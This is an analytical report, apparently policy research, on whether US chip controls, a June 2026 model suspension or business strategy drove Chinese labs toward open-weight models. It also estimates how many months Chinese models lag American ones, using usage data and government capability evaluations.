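A real weakness in the case for business strategy is that Alibaba's cloud business can explain both publishing a model and keeping one closed. Tsai had used it to explain why Alibaba publishes. It is also the obvious explanation for the difference between Alibaba and Moonshot, which has no cloud business through which to sell a closed model. An explanation that fits both decisions equally well could not have predicted either. Business strategy works better as an explanation for Baidu, because something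 identifiable changed just before the company changed its approach.

Some of the new caution is about security. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all weakened their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Moonshot says the published version solves 81% of the problems on a hard cyber test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

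### Beijing's draft limits on exporting models

The Chinese government may restrict open weights whether or not releasing them is profitable. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to China's top models (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). Later that month Huang and Li wrote in the Wall Street Journal that officials were considering a stricter review of models before release. If the review found sensitive technology, a laboratory might have to delay the model or keep it from some users, such as foreign companies. Their sources said that officials feared adversaries could use published technology against China, and that the talks were at an early stage.

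On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry then formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register in the meantime before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad. It exempted technology that developers had already made public.

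Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out which models would need a licence. The draft covers the weights, source code and design of any model that meets one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

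The size test is the one most likely to matter at first. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

which is about five times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. But the model is well over the size limit, as is Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters. V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is under both numerical limits, though its ranking could still bring it in.

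The draft does not ban open weights, even for models this large. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's answers to reporters, in which officials said that developers who publish restricted AI technology could get a nearly automatic licence. They also said that selling foreigners access to a restricted model through an online service would not need a licence, but that putting a copy on a customer's servers abroad would.

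Selling access would therefore be slightly simpler than publishing, which may have made it easier for Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed. That difference can't have forced the decision, because Moonshot published a larger model under the same interim rules. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

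On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of the rules as unsettled. If Beijing adopts them as drafted, laboratories will still be able to publish, but the government will be able to refuse them a licence. Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted in August that gradual restrictions would begin in late 2028, after the Chinese market had consolidated and foreign customers had come to depend on Chinese cloud companies. The draft came about two years earlier than they predicted, and the ministry justified it mainly on security grounds.

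### How chip controls could have shaped prices and strategy

The commercial case shows that laboratories had good reasons to publish model weights and customers had good reasons to switch to open-weight models, but it does not rule out that chip controls influenced those reasons.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said of Chinese laboratories, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." A shortage of chips may be one reason they could not win, in which case the controls helped create the business case for giving models away. But the controls were not the only cause. Chinese laboratories were already behind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, only weeks after the first controls and too soon for those to have had much effect. Distrust of Chinese suppliers would also make it hard for the laboratories to sell closed models abroad.

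The controls could have both lowered and raised prices. Scarce chips encouraged the efficient designs that make DeepSeek's models cheap to run, but they also limit how many customers a laboratory can serve, which pushes prices up. DeepSeek said it introduced busy-hour rates "to allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests a shortage of chips, since a company with chips to spare would have little need to steer customers towards quiet hours.

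Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that Chinese companies lack chips for inference. They cite signs of spare capacity at Chinese cloud providers and point out that older chips can handle ordinary requests. Their paper came out ten days before DeepSeek's new prices took effect. DeepSeek could also be short of chips even if China as a whole has spare capacity, especially if the idle chips are slow or in the wrong data centres. The busy-hour prices are better evidence about DeepSeek itself.

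The controls' effect on customers' decisions depends on what customers would have bought without them. A generous assumption is that the controls prompted efficient designs that halved V4-Pro's price. In that case, the agent's monthly bill would have been about $1,000 without the controls, instead of $502. Switching from Opus 5 would still have saved $1,900 a month, compared with $2,400 at the actual price, so most companies that switched would probably have done so anyway.

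The same change would matter much more for a company choosing between cheap models. V4-Flash's output costs $1.32 per million tokens in busy hours, compared with $1.20 for Luna's. At double its current price, V4-Flash would cost more than twice as much as Luna, and many developers who now use DeepSeek for simple, high-volume work would have had little reason to leave OpenAI.

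## What timing and comparisons show about the cause

The three explanations make different predictions about when publication and use changed, what people did where no restriction applied, and what happened after a restriction ended.

| Explanation | Timing | Where no restriction applied | When a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls pushed Chinese laboratories to publish | Chinese laboratories publish more after October 2022 and after each tightening | Laboratories with plenty of chips publish less | Laboratories that can buy chips again publish less |
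| Lost access pushed users to open weights | Use of open-weight models jumps after 12 June 2026 | Users who kept their American models stay with them | Some users return; others stay away in case it happens again |
| Price, performance and business strategy | Use follows new models and price changes; publication follows competition | Unrestricted laboratories publish too, and users with full access also switch | Little changes |

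Dates alone show little about the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip controls, so Chinese laboratories' later work on language models could be a response to either or both. Comparing two groups is more useful if they differ mainly in the restrictions they faced.

### Software copying around four American policy dates

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open models. They used records from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. A programmer who wants to build on someone else's project usually starts by making a personal copy, called a fork, and GitHub logs the time. Jin and colleagues counted each project's weekly forks in the five weeks before and after four dates:

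- 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act became law;
- 7 October 2022, the first controls on advanced chips;
- 17 October 2023, the expansion of those controls;
- 2 December 2024, the rule on memory and chipmaking equipment.

Forks could rise after any of these dates for unrelated reasons, so Jin and colleagues make three subtractions. They first subtract the number of forks in the week before the date from the number after it. They then subtract the American change from the Chinese one, which removes anything that affected both countries equally. Finally, they calculate the same difference for projects unrelated to language models and subtract that too, in case Chinese programmers were busier in general.

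Suppose Chinese forks of language-model projects rose by 5 a week and American ones by 2, a difference of 3. If Chinese forks of other projects also rose by 1 more than American forks did, policy could account for at most 2 of those 3 extra forks.

With the four dates pooled, forks of language-model projects rose by 143 a week per 1,000 projects in the Chinese group and by 12 in the American group. These figures reflect only the first subtraction. The second leaves a gap of 131, and for the third the paper plots weekly estimates. The gap was widest around the rules that directly limited access to computing power. Jin and colleagues call this an association and do not claim that the controls caused it.

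### Problems with the fork counts

The biggest problem is how the study decides where a programmer is. It has no addresses, so it counts forks made through hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American.

The Chinese group therefore covers 18 of the day's 24 hours. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the American group covers only about 2 pm to 8 pm New York time in summer. A fork made there at 10 am counts as Chinese, as does nearly everything programmers in Europe and India do during their working day, so a jump in the "Chinese" count could come from interest almost anywhere.

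The unequal hours also affect the size of the result. If the Chinese group normally makes 1 fork per project per week and the American group makes 0.2, a 10% rise in both adds 0.10 and 0.02 forks. The Chinese response then looks five times as large, although the percentage change is the same. The reported gap is about twelvefold, so the unequal hours alone probably don't explain it, but percentage changes would be easier to interpret.

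The dates are also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised chipmaking in the United States and restricted little. The five weeks after it overlap with the five weeks before the October 2022 controls, so part of September counts as both "after" the Act and "before" the controls. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the October rule was published, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. A restriction was therefore already in force during the "before" weeks for October.

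China's National Day holiday runs from 1 to 7 October. If the study's weeks are counted back from the date of each rule, the comparison week for the October 2022 controls almost exactly matches that holiday, when Chinese programmers were probably making fewer forks. Activity would then have risen the following week even without the controls. The third subtraction should remove much of this effect, but the headline figures don't include that subtraction.

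New models also came out during the same weeks. 01.AI published its Yi models in early November 2023, within five weeks of the October expansion of the controls, and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's rule. Programmers would have copied the code of a strong new model even without new controls.

Although the study covers many projects, it has only four policy dates, and anything else that happened around one of those dates affects all the projects at once. A useful check would be to repeat the calculation for dozens of dates without a US policy change. If gaps of 0.13 often appeared on those dates too, the result would be weak evidence that the policies had an effect.

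Forks measure adoption, so even a clean result wouldn't show that the controls led Chinese laboratories to release open models. A Chinese programmer who forks the code for Meta's Llama adds to the count even if no Chinese laboratory has released anything. A chip rule also doesn't take closed models away from programmers, so it is not obvious why the rule would change what they copy within five weeks. Programmers might have expected further restrictions, but the fork records can't show whether they did.

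### Research on using less computing

Jin and colleagues also looked at research papers, where the link to chip controls is easier to understand, because if Chinese researchers are short of chips, they should work more on getting by with fewer. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six topics, including shrinking models, running them faster, and running them on phones and other small devices. They then compared each quarter's Chinese and American counts with those for the third quarter of 2022, just before the October controls. The Chinese counts grew relative to the American ones, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a change in China's "relative research emphasis".

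The calculation uses numbers of papers, though, not shares of each country's research. Suppose both countries begin with 1,000 AI papers, of which 100 are about efficiency. China later publishes 3,000 papers, 300 of them on efficiency, and the United States 2,000, with 200 on efficiency. Efficiency is still 10% of each country's research, but the measure has risen from 0 to

(300 − 200) − (100 − 100) = 100

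Chinese AI research has grown quickly, and the study describes China as the world leader in the number of AI publications. The study counts each author's contribution separately, so larger Chinese research teams would also raise China's count. The data include only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether China's count was already growing faster than other countries'.

A much better test would use the same papers but divide each count by the country's total number of AI papers. This would show whether Chinese researchers turned towards efficiency after October 2022. If they did, that would support the view that scarce chips encouraged cheaper models, but it would not explain why laboratories published the models.

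### Releases before the controls and outside them

Chinese groups published model weights before the first chip controls. Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute, released smaller versions of their PanGu-α model in 2021. Tsinghua University released GLM-130B in August 2022, after training it on 768 Nvidia A100s that spring and summer. Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua, still uses the GLM name.

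These examples show that Chinese developers had reasons to publish other than chip controls, but not that companies would have given away their best commercial products. GLM-130B was a research model, and people had to apply for the weights and agree not to use them commercially. Tsinghua trained it on about 400 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took around a tenth as much computation as DeepSeek's V3.

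| Date | American restriction | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | Smaller PanGu-α models (Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory) |
| July 2022 | | BLOOM (BigScience, an international research project trained in France) |
| August 2022 | | GLM-130B (Tsinghua) |
| October 2022 | First chip controls | |
| February to July 2023 | | Llama for researchers, then Llama 2 for most businesses (Meta) |
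| August to September 2023 | | First Qwen model (Alibaba); Mistral 7B (Mistral) |
| October 2023 | Chip controls extended | |
| November 2023 | | First DeepSeek models; Yi (01.AI) |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | DeepSeek V3 |
| April to August 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed | Qwen3 (Alibaba); Kimi K2 (Moonshot); gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
| December 2025 | | Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) |
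| January 2026 | H200 policy loosened | |

Alibaba published its first Qwen model ten months after the first chip controls, but only 16 days after Meta released Llama 2. It must have been working on Qwen long before then, though it could have decided to give the weights away late. Within weeks of DeepSeek's R1 release, Baidu announced that it would publish its main model. Both moves followed a competitor's release more closely than a new chip rule. That favours business strategy as the explanation, but two cases could be coincidence.

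Chinese laboratories kept publishing models both during the 2025 halt in sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and after Nvidia said sales would resume. Alibaba published Qwen3 about two weeks after Washington stopped the sales in April, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July, days before Nvidia's announcement. But the laboratories had probably trained those models on chips they already had, and a few months is too short to show how a lasting change in supply would affect their plans.

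Developers not subject to chip controls have also released open-weight models. BLOOM was a research project, Meta made its money from advertising, and OpenAI kept its best models closed when it released gpt-oss. None of them is a close comparison for DeepSeek or Moonshot, which trail the leading companies and release the weights of their main products.

Mistral is a closer match for Moonshot because it also trailed the American leaders, but it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. It withheld the weights of its best model in February 2024, but in December 2025 it published those of its new flagship, Mistral Large 3, under a licence that allows commercial use. A company not subject to chip controls thus made much the same choice as Moonshot. This is one comparison, and Mistral may have lacked the money for enough computing power, but it suggests that trailing the leaders can be enough reason to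 publish weights.

The order of releases rules out the idea that Chinese laboratories turned to open weights only because the United States restricted their access to chips. Chinese laboratories still publish more leading open-weight models than anyone else, and the controls may have contributed to that, but the order of releases can't show how much.

### Weekly use around the June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 should be an easier test, because it had a clear start and end and OpenRouter publishes weekly figures. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, adds up the tokens of the nine most-used models by country. By the last week of November, Chinese models had led for 31 weeks in a row, according to its article *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026). Their lead therefore began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before the suspension.

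Chinese models had also led American models in token use for much of March and early April. Figures in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比漲近12%* (2026) put the American share of combined American and Chinese tokens at 41% in the week of 9 March. Three weeks later, it was 19%.

In the table below, the weeks marked with an asterisk come from dividing the next week's total by its growth rate. For the week of 25 May, that gives 14.19 ÷ 1.2749 ≈ 11.13 trillion Chinese tokens and 3.20 ÷ 0.7547 ≈ 4.24 trillion American ones. The American part is then

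4.24 ÷ (4.24 + 11.13) ≈ 28%

| Week beginning | Chinese tokens (trillions) | American tokens (trillions) | American part | Changes in the top nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 12.96 | 3.03 | 19% | Free Qwen model leads |
| 6 April* | 5.83 | 4.07 | 41% | |
| 13 April | 4.44 | 4.91 | 52% | |
| 25 May* | 11.13 | 4.24 | 28% | |
| 1 June | 14.19 | 3.20 | 18% | MiniMax M3 enters |
| 8 June (suspension begins on the 12th) | 18.42 | 5.72 | 24% | Claude Opus 4.8 enters |
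| 15 June | 18.81 | 5.76 | 23% | |
| 22 June | 20.39 | 4.25 | 17% | GLM-5.2 replaces Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 29 June (Fable 5 returns on 1 July) | 23.45 | 4.28 | 15% | Step 3.7 Flash enters |
| 6 July | 27.58 | 6.33 | 19% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra enters |
| 13 July | 36.11 | 7.28 | 17% | |
| 20 July | 33.00 | 2.34 | 7% | Both Claude Opus models leave |
| 27 July* | 28.13 | 4.38 | 13% | |
| 3 August | 34.25 | 9.17 | 21% | |

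The swings in April were far larger than any in June. In the week of 30 March, two free models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, processed 5.86 trillion of the 12.96 trillion tokens used on Chinese models, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸 AI 模型調用量 連五周超美*. Two weeks later, the Chinese total had fallen by two thirds and American models were briefly ahead, according to Coinlive. The American share rose from 19% to 52% in those two weeks without a suspension, so a change of a few points during a suspension is very weak evidence of its effect.

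Chinese models also did not grow unusually fast after Fable 5 was suspended. Their total had risen 30% in the week of 8 June, most of which came before the suspension. It rose 2% in the first full week without Fable 5, 8% in the next and 15% in the week Fable 5 returned. Growth that summer was fastest in the week of 13 July, at 31%.

### What the top nine leave out

The American share fell from 23% to 17% in the second full week of the suspension, but most of that fall comes from counting only nine models, so it is weak evidence of a delayed reaction.

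The same problem had already affected the weeks before the suspension. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 29 May, and use of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, fell 38% the following week (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑*). Some of those users had presumably moved to the new version, but it was not yet in the top nine, so the American total did not include it.

*18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (宋, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 entered the list a week later with 1.25 trillion tokens, up 8% from the week before. It must therefore have processed about 1.16 trillion in the week of 1 June. Adding those tokens raises the American share for that week from 18% to between 23% and 24%, about the same as in the next two weeks.

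Something similar happened in the week of 22 June, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped out of ninth place. The week before, it must have had between about 1.27 trillion and 1.69 trillion tokens. The upper limit is the total for Opus 4.8, which was eighth (宋, 2026, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*). The lower limit is the total for GLM-5.2, which was just outside the list, calculated from its growth rate (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑*).

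Removing Sonnet therefore took 1.27 to 1.69 trillion tokens out of the American count, which fell by 1.51 trillion. If Sonnet's actual use stayed the same, the American share that week was 21 to 23%, not 17%. Sonnet may have lost some users, but use of the other American models on the list hardly changed.

The growth in Chinese models that week is also partly an artefact, because GLM-5.2 was counted only after it entered the list. Counting it in both weeks reduces the rise from 8% to under 2%.

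The American total again changed when Fable 5 returned, rising 48% to 6.33 trillion tokens in the week of 6 July. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had just entered the top nine, accounted for 2.04 trillion of those tokens and 3.06 trillion the following week, according to 宋 (2026), in *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so its growth isn't evidence that users returned to closed ones.

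The American models on the list, excluding Nemotron, processed 4.25, 4.28, 4.29 and 4.22 trillion tokens in the four weeks from 22 June. Fable 5 was unavailable in the first week, came back during the second and was available throughout the last two, but its return made no visible difference to the weekly totals.

By the week of 20 July, the list had become almost useless for this purpose. Both Claude Opus models fell out of the top nine, leaving Nemotron as the only American model, and the American total was 2.34 trillion tokens, according to 世界新聞網's *中國AI模型使用度冠全球 連13周超美*. That total excludes the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had 13.19 trillion tokens in Taboga's full count for the same week.

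Other events around the end of the suspension also moved users between models. An anonymous model called Owl Alpha ranked fourth in the week of 22 June, with roughly 3.5 trillion tokens. On 30 June the Chinese delivery company Meituan revealed that Owl Alpha was a test version of its LongCat-2.0, and the model disappeared from OpenRouter the next day (宋, 2026, *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑*). Its users had to choose another model in the same week that Fable 5 came back. The newspaper had apparently not counted Owl Alpha as Chinese, so any users who switched to another ranked Chinese model made Chinese use appear to grow.

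### Price changes left a clearer trace

Use of Tencent's Hy3 model changed much more visibly that summer. Tencent offered the model free for a limited time in July, and its use reached 11.5 trillion tokens in the week of July 13, nearly a third of the Chinese total. The free version left OpenRouter during the following week. World Journal reports 1.76 trillion tokens for the free version that week and 3.94 trillion for the paid one, together about half the free version's total a week earlier.

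Use of American models also responded to price. Their weekly total more than doubled to 9.17 trillion tokens in the week of 3 August, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國大模型周調用量連續15周居全球首位*. OpenAI was then discounting its Luna model, whose daily use on OpenRouter rose almost 14-fold during the offer. The total most likely jumped because Luna entered the top nine, though some of the increase may again come from models that were just outside the list before.

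GLM-5.2 seemed best placed to benefit from the suspension, because Zhipu advertised it as an alternative within a day. Its weights came out on 17 June, and it processed 1.27 trillion tokens that week, then 2.11, 2.58, 3.19 and 3.65 trillion over the next four. MiniMax's M3, another Chinese model, came out at the start of June and processed 2.50 trillion tokens in its first week and 4.32 trillion in its second. The suspension began only on the fifth day of that second week. The two models differ in price and purpose, but M3's early usage shows that growth like GLM-5.2's does not require an unusual event.

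Going by the figures in 世界新聞網's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*, the American share was about 18% in the week of 5 October, the same as the reported figure for the week before the suspension. The top-nine problem affects this comparison too. Still, if a lasting fear of cut-offs had driven many OpenRouter users away from American models, we would expect the American share to have fallen by then.

The counts are therefore evidence against a sudden shift from American to Chinese models in June, but they could miss slower moves by large companies and open-weight fallbacks that hardly anyone runs.

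### What Fable 5 users did next

Weekly totals can't show whether the people who lost Fable 5 were the ones who turned to other models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed individual programmers through the suspension, using public GitHub work by people who write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can add a line to each piece of work naming the Claude model that helped produce it.

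Hua looked at pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 for at least one during the three days it was available. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Claude Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July and never named Fable 5.

| Period | Pull requests by the 297 that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First release, 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
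| Suspension | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the work visible in this study moved to another closed model from the same American company. Use of Opus 4.8 also rose on OpenRouter, by 36% in the first full week without Fable 5, compared with 8% the week before.

The developers had little obvious reason to go further. They opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after its return. Hua also measured the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero or a few points.

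Merging is a weak measure of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them did 95% of the merges, usually within half an hour. Fable 5 may have written better code without developers accepting it any faster. But developers who could keep working at much the same pace would have felt little pressure to find a new supplier.

The reason only 26.9% of the work went back to Fable 5 is less clear. Some developers may have tried it in June because it was new, or found Opus 4.8 good enough and cheaper. Others may have feared another suspension. Fear of losing Fable 5 in particular might lead someone to stay with Opus 4.8, but fear of losing every American model would not, because Opus 4.8 is also American.

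The study is also poorly suited to finding people who left Claude. It identifies the model from a line in a pull request that names a Claude model, so a developer who started using GLM-5.2 in another program drops out of the percentages. The daily totals include pull requests without that line, but they don't show what replaced Claude. The 74.6% is therefore a share of the work that stayed with Claude, and it doesn't show how many of the 297 also began using an open-weight model.

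The sample also leaves out several other groups. Companies mostly keep their code in private projects, which Hua could not collect, and people who use AI for legal work, translation or research rarely open pull requests. Anyone who waited more than three days to try Fable 5 is also absent. The 297 were keen early users, and those who were already active had a median of 34 pull requests in the two weeks before the release. A cautious bank or a foreign government might have responded very differently.

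### Users who had not lost access

American companies are another comparison, because no government order had cut them off from American models before June 2026. If lost access were the main reason companies chose Chinese models, American companies should have been slow to adopt them.

Yet according to 宋's July report, Chinese models accounted for more than 30% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in every week from 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The Decoder gives the same range for all OpenRouter traffic, so one of the two is probably wrong about whose usage the figures cover. Either way, the increase came months before the suspension. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in the same report, said American companies had at first cared little about which model they used but now treated cost as central.

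Comparisons between scientists in China and elsewhere provide less certain evidence. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mentioned Chinese open models in titles and abstracts at roughly similar rates. Dunivin searched full papers and found much heavier use at Chinese institutions (37%) than where there was no link to China (9%). Dunivin's figures are better evidence of use because scientists often use a model without naming it in the abstract. Lost access may have contributed to the heavier use in China, but the 9% elsewhere needs a different explanation.

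Jin and colleagues also searched American patents and found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek, while Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appeared often. Researchers at American companies do mention Chinese models in their papers. Lawyers may discourage inventors from naming Chinese technology in a patent, so public documents could understate how much American companies use it.

### Data that could separate the explanations

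OpenRouter could improve the test of the June suspension with records it already has. It could compare later model use by accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with that of similar accounts that used Opus 4.8, counting every model and not just the top nine. If the Fable 5 accounts moved more of their work to open-weight models than the Opus 4.8 accounts did, and the difference remained after 1 July, that would be good evidence that the suspension changed what people used.

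Comparing American with foreign accounts would work less well, because both lost access at the same moment. But Americans had less reason to fear a future order against them, so a difference between the two groups that grew slowly over the following months might show the effect of that fear.

Companies' contracts and tests would show more about fallbacks than usage records would. They would show whether a company began evaluating an open-weight model after 12 June, how much it spent on the evaluation, and whether it had already planned the work in May. Interviews after the event are weaker evidence, because a manager who switched to save money might later describe the choice as a precaution.

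OpenAI's 2024 block on Chinese developers could also be informative, because Microsoft's business customers in China kept access to the same models. Records from Chinese cloud companies could show whether the blocked developers moved to open-weight models, closed Chinese models or Microsoft.

To judge whether chip shortages led laboratories to release models, we would still need to know how many chips each laboratory had when it decided to release one, and how many customers it was turning away. Internal forecasts from before a release would be especially useful because they would show whether managers expected outside hosts to relieve a shortage.

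The H200 deliveries that began in August 2026 may eventually help test whether chip controls drove the shift, because ByteDance and Tencent received chips before other Chinese developers. If the two companies then closed more of their models than rivals that received none, that would support the chip explanation. But both also have large cloud businesses, which already gave them a reason to keep models closed, so the comparison would also need to include their release decisions from before August.

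## Whether chip controls have held back Chinese capability

The chip controls may have worked even if they had little effect on the shift to open weights, since the US government's stated aim was to keep powerful computing away from the Chinese military. They could have succeeded without stopping Chinese AI if they lengthened the capability lag (the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail American ones) or left China with less computing power in use.

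A Chinese laboratory with few chips might train an excellent model but be unable to run many copies of it, which would matter to an army that wanted thousands of agents working at once. Evaluators can measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and analysts can estimate how many chips China has, but they can only guess what either figure would have been without the controls.

### Measuring the lag

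The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. In a May evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

The method treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Every model gets an ability score, θ, and every task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

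1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

V4-Pro scores about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The scores are the ones that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260, so its odds are better by a factor of

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

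If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate programs into another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

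Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Zhipu placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a shorter lag. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open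 model's main score has to be higher.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skill at cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's attacks on simulated networks, including one attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best closed models at cyberattacks.

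Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent results. In October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro and American models, five subject areas | About 8 months |
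| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, four subject areas | About 6 months, from the release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

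### Why the estimates differ

Public tests tend to make the lag look shorter, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that an outside host may run an open model badly, which would make the lag look longer. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce the developers' scores on a public test.

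The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind at its release in June. Without a successor, the lag would have been about nine months by September.

Some claims of parity compare scores instead of measuring the gap in months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. Whether that lead is small depends on how fast scores are rising. If they rise 3% a year, it is almost a year's progress.

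Developers' own results can also make their models look stronger than they are. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). But when British and American government testers asked K3 to exploit 41 real software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, so open models were improving even though they remained behind.

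A lag of six to eight months is the best supported of these estimates for general ability, because it allows for the weakness of public tests. None of the estimates covers the period before the controls. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models in general found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14, but it starts only in 2023.

### What a tenth of the computing power would predict

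Suppose the computing power that goes into the leading training runs grows fivefold a year, and one developer always has a tenth of what the leader has. On computing power alone, it would reach the leader's present level after

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 17 months

A tenth of a leading American laboratory's computing is a reasonable estimate for a Chinese laboratory, though perhaps too high for the smaller ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates, speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, about 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5, a model released in January 2026 with a similar score on Epoch AI's index.

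The measured lag is less than half of 17 months. With fivefold growth, a lag of eight months corresponds to a shortfall in computing power of only

5^(8 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.9 times

Something else must therefore account for the remaining factor of about 3.4 (10 ÷ 2.9), or nearly 6 if the true lag is four months.

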